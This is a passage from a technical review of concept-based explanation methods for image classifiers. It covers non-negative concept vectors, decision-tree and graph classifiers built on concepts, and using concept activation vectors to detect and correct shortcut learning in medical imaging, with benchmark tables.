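where w contains the class weights and w_⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to all the concepts. In the four-position example, η is 0.78. In their experiments, they added concepts until η reached 0.5, so half of the squared length of the class weights remained outside the named concepts.

In one example, the network classified a photo as a police van mainly because of two concepts, which showed windows and the vehicle's markings. Only the extra concept, mostly background, counted against the class.

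When Vielhaben and colleagues removed concepts from ResNet-50's input images, accuracy fell faster for MCD's concepts than for ACE's. Their version of ICE seemed to find only one relevant concept per photo, but it used PCA rather than NMF, so the test doesn't compare MCD with NCAVs. Subspaces may be harder to understand, since people in the study by Elisha and colleagues recognized MCD's concepts less often than ACE's.

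### Concepts as inputs to a new classifier

Some methods keep the NCAVs but replace the classifier head. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* describes TreeICE, which averages each concept's scores over a photo and trains a decision tree to predict the network's label from these averages. Each branch compares one average with a threshold. For one bird, the first branch tests for a yellow body, and further tests lead to the label "Canada warbler".

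The tree can express combinations such as "concept 2 and concept 8", which people may find easier to follow than a sum of weights. But ICE's linear explanation takes its weights directly from ResNet-50's head, which is itself a weighted sum. The tree instead learns new rules that imitate the network's predictions, so a path through it shows how the tree reached a label, which may not be how the network reached it. The tree can also learn from the true labels, which makes it a classifier in its own right.

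Hossain and colleagues build a classifier based on a graph of concepts. They cut each photo into overlapping patches, compute activations with a network whose weights stay fixed, and find concepts with NMF. Each concept is a node in the graph. Its value is the average of the patches' activations, weighted by how strongly each patch shows the concept, with weak scores set to zero. A graph attention network, which learns how much each node should draw on the others, then classifies the photo.

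The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random photo of one class above a random photo of the other. The first three collections contain photos of skin lesions, and the ImageNet test covers only ambulances and recreational vehicles.

| Photos | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with concept graph | MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV2 with concept graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.891 | 0.923 | 0.912 | 0.892 |
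| PH2 | 0.903 | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.913 |
| Derm7pt | 0.828 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.956 |

The concept graph improved every result for ResNet-50 and worsened every result for MobileNetV2. On PH2, the ResNet-50 version used an average of only two of its ten concepts per photo, but PH2 has just 200 photos, about 30 of them used for testing.

The concepts also restrict this "concept bottleneck model" less than its name suggests. Each node receives the full activations of its patches, not only the concept's scores, so a node for wheels can also pass on information about other things in the patches, such as lettering beside the wheel. When Hossain and colleagues removed the most important nodes first, the output fell faster than when nodes were removed in random order, so the importance ranking reflects how the new classifier works. The ranking does not explain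 the original ResNet-50, which classified the photos with a different head.

### Activations with negative values

Transformer layers usually produce negative activations, which NMF can approximate only as zero. For a class with weights (1, −1), an activation of (3, −2) gives a logit of 5, but its closest non-negative approximation, (3, 0), gives 3, however many concepts are used. Bhusal and colleagues therefore limit FACE to CNNs and leave transformers to future work.

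A sparse autoencoder can keep the scores non-negative while allowing negative entries in the concept vectors. For example, it could represent the activation (3, −2) exactly with a score of 1 for the concept vector (3, −2). However, one concept can then cancel another's contribution to a channel.

MCD does not restrict signs either. Vielhaben and colleagues applied it to Swin, a vision transformer. Like ResNet-50, Swin averages the feature vectors at its final positions before a linear layer, so the logit splits into contributions in the same way. Showing the concepts as heatmaps also requires each position to represent roughly the same part of the image throughout the network. A CNN's design encourages this, but a transformer has to learn it in training.

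## Using concept vectors to find and correct shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives the example of a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network relied on markers that differed between hospitals, which predicted the label because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Such a network can do well on held-out images from the same hospitals, which contain the same markers, but fail at a new hospital.

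A CAV for the suspected shortcut can help an analyst find the affected images and correct the network.

### Finding the affected images

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, search datasets for shortcuts such as band-aids, which appear mostly next to benign skin lesions. They learn a vector v from a few known examples and compute a bias score for every image:

bias score of x = v · f_l(x)

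A person looks through the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels. The researchers then refit the vector with the corrected labels and repeat the search. They reduce each channel to its maximum over all positions, so a band-aid counts the same wherever it appears in the photo.

The images with and without the shortcut should come from the same class. If the band-aid photos were mostly benign and the others mostly malignant, the vector would also represent the difference between benign and malignant lesions.

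NCAVs need no labels, but Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues point out two drawbacks of factorization for this purpose. Someone has to inspect the directions to see which one represents the artifact, and possibly none does.

A high bias score suggests that an image contains the shortcut, not that the network uses it.

### Projecting the direction out

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, correct a network by inserting an extra step between layer l and the classifier head. If a is an image's activation, m_N is the average activation of images without the shortcut, and v has length one, the step replaces a with

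a′ = a − [v · (a − m_N)] v

Every image then lies equally far along v, so the head can no longer use differences in that direction. The method needs no retraining if the shortcut appeared in only one class, because the head already correctly classifies images that lack the shortcut.

The result depends on the choice of vector. In the earlier six-image example, suppose the concept is a hospital marker that moves an activation by (1, 0), while brightness moves it by (1, 1). The logit is a_1 + a_2 and m_N is (1, 1). The table compares the same image without and with the marker.

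| Image | Original activation and logit | After projecting out the difference of means | After projecting out the classifier's normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without marker | (2, 2), logit 4 | (1, 2), logit 3 | (2, 2), logit 4 |
| With marker | (3, 2), logit 5 | (1, 2), logit 3 | (2.5, 2.5), logit 5 |

Projecting out the difference of means removes the marker's effect, but it also changes the logit of the image without the marker, because it erases the brightness information that the first coordinate also carried. Projecting out the classifier's normal leaves that image's logit unchanged, but the marker still raises the logit by 1. *ShortKit-ML*, which presents a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, also warns that directions associated with a bias may persist after projection.

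### Penalizing sensitivity

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, instead train the head further with an added penalty:

loss = classification loss + λ · D(x)²

D(x) is the concept sensitivity along the shortcut's CAV, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The layers up to l stay frozen because changing them could change what the CAV represents. In the marker example, the penalty is λ if the CAV is the difference of means but zero if it is the classifier's normal vector, so training with the normal vector would not correct the shortcut.

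For a network with several classes, the penalty becomes

λ · [m_1·D_1(x) + m_2·D_2(x) + …]²

where D_k(x) is the sensitivity of class k's logit and the analyst chooses the numbers m_k. If they are all 1, sensitivities of 2 and −2 cancel, although the shortcut strongly favors one class over the other. Dreyer and colleagues therefore draw each m_k at random from 1 and −1 for every image. The average penalty is then λ times the sum of the squared sensitivities, which is 8λ in this case.

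Setting all but one of the numbers to zero limits the correction to one class. Dreyer and colleagues used this to stop a network from associating timestamps with the tench, a fish, without making it worse at recognizing digital clocks. The doctor in the diabetic retinopathy study wanted HMA to count less for level 1 only, which would have required this kind of correction.

They compared the methods on three networks and four datasets, using difference-of-means vectors. On test images with the shortcut, the penalty gave the highest accuracy in eleven of the twelve cases and tied with projection in the other. One shortcut occurred naturally in a collection of celebrity photos, where people with visible collars were rarely blond. On photos with collars, the penalty raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy at recognizing blond hair from 58.3% to 77.6%, but lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test set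 from 96.6% to 92.0%.

Projection sometimes greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. With a shortcut hidden in the pixel values of skin photos, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images fell from 84.2% to 19.7% with projection and to 78.7% with the penalty.

Like the TCAV score, the penalty relies on a derivative, so it can miss a shortcut whose effect on the logit has leveled off.

### A reproducibility study with few counterexamples

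Dreyer and colleagues had large datasets. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods with little data and very strong shortcuts, which they consider more realistic for medicine. They used five image collections, each with two classes:

- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square determines the class, and the background's brightness is the shortcut.
- **Smiling:** the network has to recognize smiles in celebrity photos, and the opacity of a watermark is the shortcut.
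- **Blond:** the task is to recognize blond hair, and the person's gender is the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17:** the task is to detect breast cancer metastases in tissue, and the shortcut is a color cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** the task is to tell growing ovarian follicles from immature ones, and their size is the shortcut.

Each of the first four collections had two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the shortcut, compared with 2% of the other. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had it, compared with 2% of the other. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so the smallest group had eight training and two validation images. The Follicles collection of 1,507 images kept its original proportions.

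The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and then tried to correct each model in five ways. One was projection, here followed by further training, and another was the sensitivity penalty. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO trains the whole network with more weight on the groups where it does worst.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each photo until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the photo's true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered photo to the training set with its original label.

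The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. In a symmetric dataset, a network that relied entirely on the shortcut would score about 50%, because it would be right for two combinations and wrong for the other two.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Projection | Penalty | CFKD | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
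| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
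| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

Projection raised average accuracy across the nine datasets from 64.7% to 75.2%, and the penalty raised it to 78.9%. Projection was more dependable, improving accuracy on every dataset. The penalty usually helped more, but it did not improve accuracy on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, and small changes to its settings could change the result drastically. Neither method helped much when the shortcut was gender, which involves many facial features.

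CFKD had the highest average, 84.1%, but it also had extra help from a teacher network, which was trained on balanced data and stood in for a human expert. Bender also helped develop CFKD.

### The labels that correction needs

Every method except CFKD requires labels showing which images contain the shortcut. For the results above, Delzer and Bender supplied the true labels. They then tried to obtain labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that each group reflects a different way of reaching the prediction.

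SpRAy's labels were almost perfect for Squares. For the symmetric version of Smiling, only 20% of the images SpRAy placed in one of the two small groups belonged there. For four of the nine datasets, it produced no usable labels. Fully automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to outline the groups by hand on a plot.

With SpRAy's labels, the penalty scored 57.0% on the symmetric version of Smiling, versus 68.7% with the true labels. On Follicles it scored 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. Projection still improved results on all five datasets that Delzer and Bender tested with SpRAy's labels.

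Even with correct labels, two validation images per small group are too few for choosing a layer, vector and penalty strength. Follicles had more validation images, but the choice was still wrong. Projection with an SVM vector did best on the validation set but scored 76.6% on the test images, while a PatternCAV with otherwise identical settings would have scored 81.1%. An analyst would need a large balanced test set to discover this.

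### Scoring concepts together

When concepts are correlated, scoring them separately can flag several as possible shortcuts even if the network uses only one. The analyst has to identify that one before correcting it. Suppose a layer's activation depends only on a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Scored alone, income explains 0.6² = 36% of the activation's variance. If the analyst accounts for sex first, income explains none of the remaining variance.

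ICON decomposition, the method of Rane and colleagues, scores all the concepts together, along with the outcome that the network predicts. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Find the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activation values that vary together most strongly. This technique is called partial least squares.
2. Subtract this pair from the data and look for the next one, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the shared variation.
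3. For each pair, add the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the earlier ones did not explain.
4. Add up each concept's credit over all the pairs and divide by the layer's total variance.

The concept shares, the outcome share and an unexplained share add up to 1. A large unexplained share may mean that an important concept is missing or that the layer represents one non-linearly.

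Step 3 divides the variance that concepts share by a convention, which can give the wrong answer. If a network used income, but the layer's activations correlated slightly more strongly with sex, step 3 would credit the shared variance to sex. Each concept's share also describes a layer's activations, so an analyst has to trace the concepts to the logit to see which ones still matter there.

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on 90 networks trained on simulated images, where they knew each concept's true share of variance. On a scale from 0 to 1, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the logit, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods at each layer. At the logit, one other method was slightly better, at 0.14 to ICON's 0.15. Part of ICON's advantage over CAVs comes from the test defining importance as a share of variance, which CAV scores don't measure.

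They then inserted a picture of a microscope lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma photos in a skin cancer dataset and trained a VGG16 on each version. As the lens became more common, the share of the logit that ICON attributed to it, among the supplied concepts and diagnoses, rose from about 0% to 43%.

Rane and colleagues tested for false alarms by auditing the network trained without the lens. They used photos in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's share for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. A linear classifier's score rose to as much as 12%, and the scores from both kinds of CAV stayed high.

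In a similar test, a timestamp absent from every network's training data received about 9% of the importance with difference-of-means vectors and anywhere from 0.5% to 11% with the original kind of CAV. A better estimate of the direction therefore did not solve the problem of correlated concepts. The tests assume that an artifact absent from training has no influence, which is plausible but not certain because a network can react to something unfamiliar.

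### From a suspect to a test

Rane and colleagues trained a network on brain scans to distinguish people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON identified sex as the main concept behind the prediction. Linear classifiers also gave sex a high score, but they gave importance to body mass index and past addiction too.

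The researchers then trained the network on a sample in which sex was unrelated to binge drinking. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so it had lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. This result supports ICON's explanation without relying on its calculations. The scans may still contain a weak sign of binge drinking, since the accuracy was slightly above 50%.

TCAV can miss a shortcut if nobody thinks to test the right concept. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, used TCAV on a network that detects abnormalities in endoscopy images. "Polyp" had a score of 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones, while "instrument" was not significant. A separate analysis, which grouped images by the features behind their predictions, showed that the network also used the insertion tube and a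 green overlay from a device that shows the endoscope's position. An analyst could collect examples of the overlay for a CAV, or erase it from the images and see whether the predictions change.

*S²COPE* (2026) describes a case where researchers did make such a change. In a collection of 29,967 skin photos, colored calibration patches appear mainly with benign lesions. Instead of CAVs, the method uses a model trained on images and text to propose concepts in words. It produced names such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without labels for the patches.

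The researchers used labels for the patches to decide which of these concepts to filter out, then retrained the classifier on the remaining photos. The filter removed 83.4% of the photos with patches, and 95.5% of the photos it removed contained a patch.

To measure the effect, they inserted patches into photos of malignant lesions that the classifier had recognized correctly. The patches made it miss 74.9% of them before the correction and 59.9% afterward. The researchers had used the concept names to find the right photos, but removing most of those photos from the training data left most of the shortcut's effect in place.
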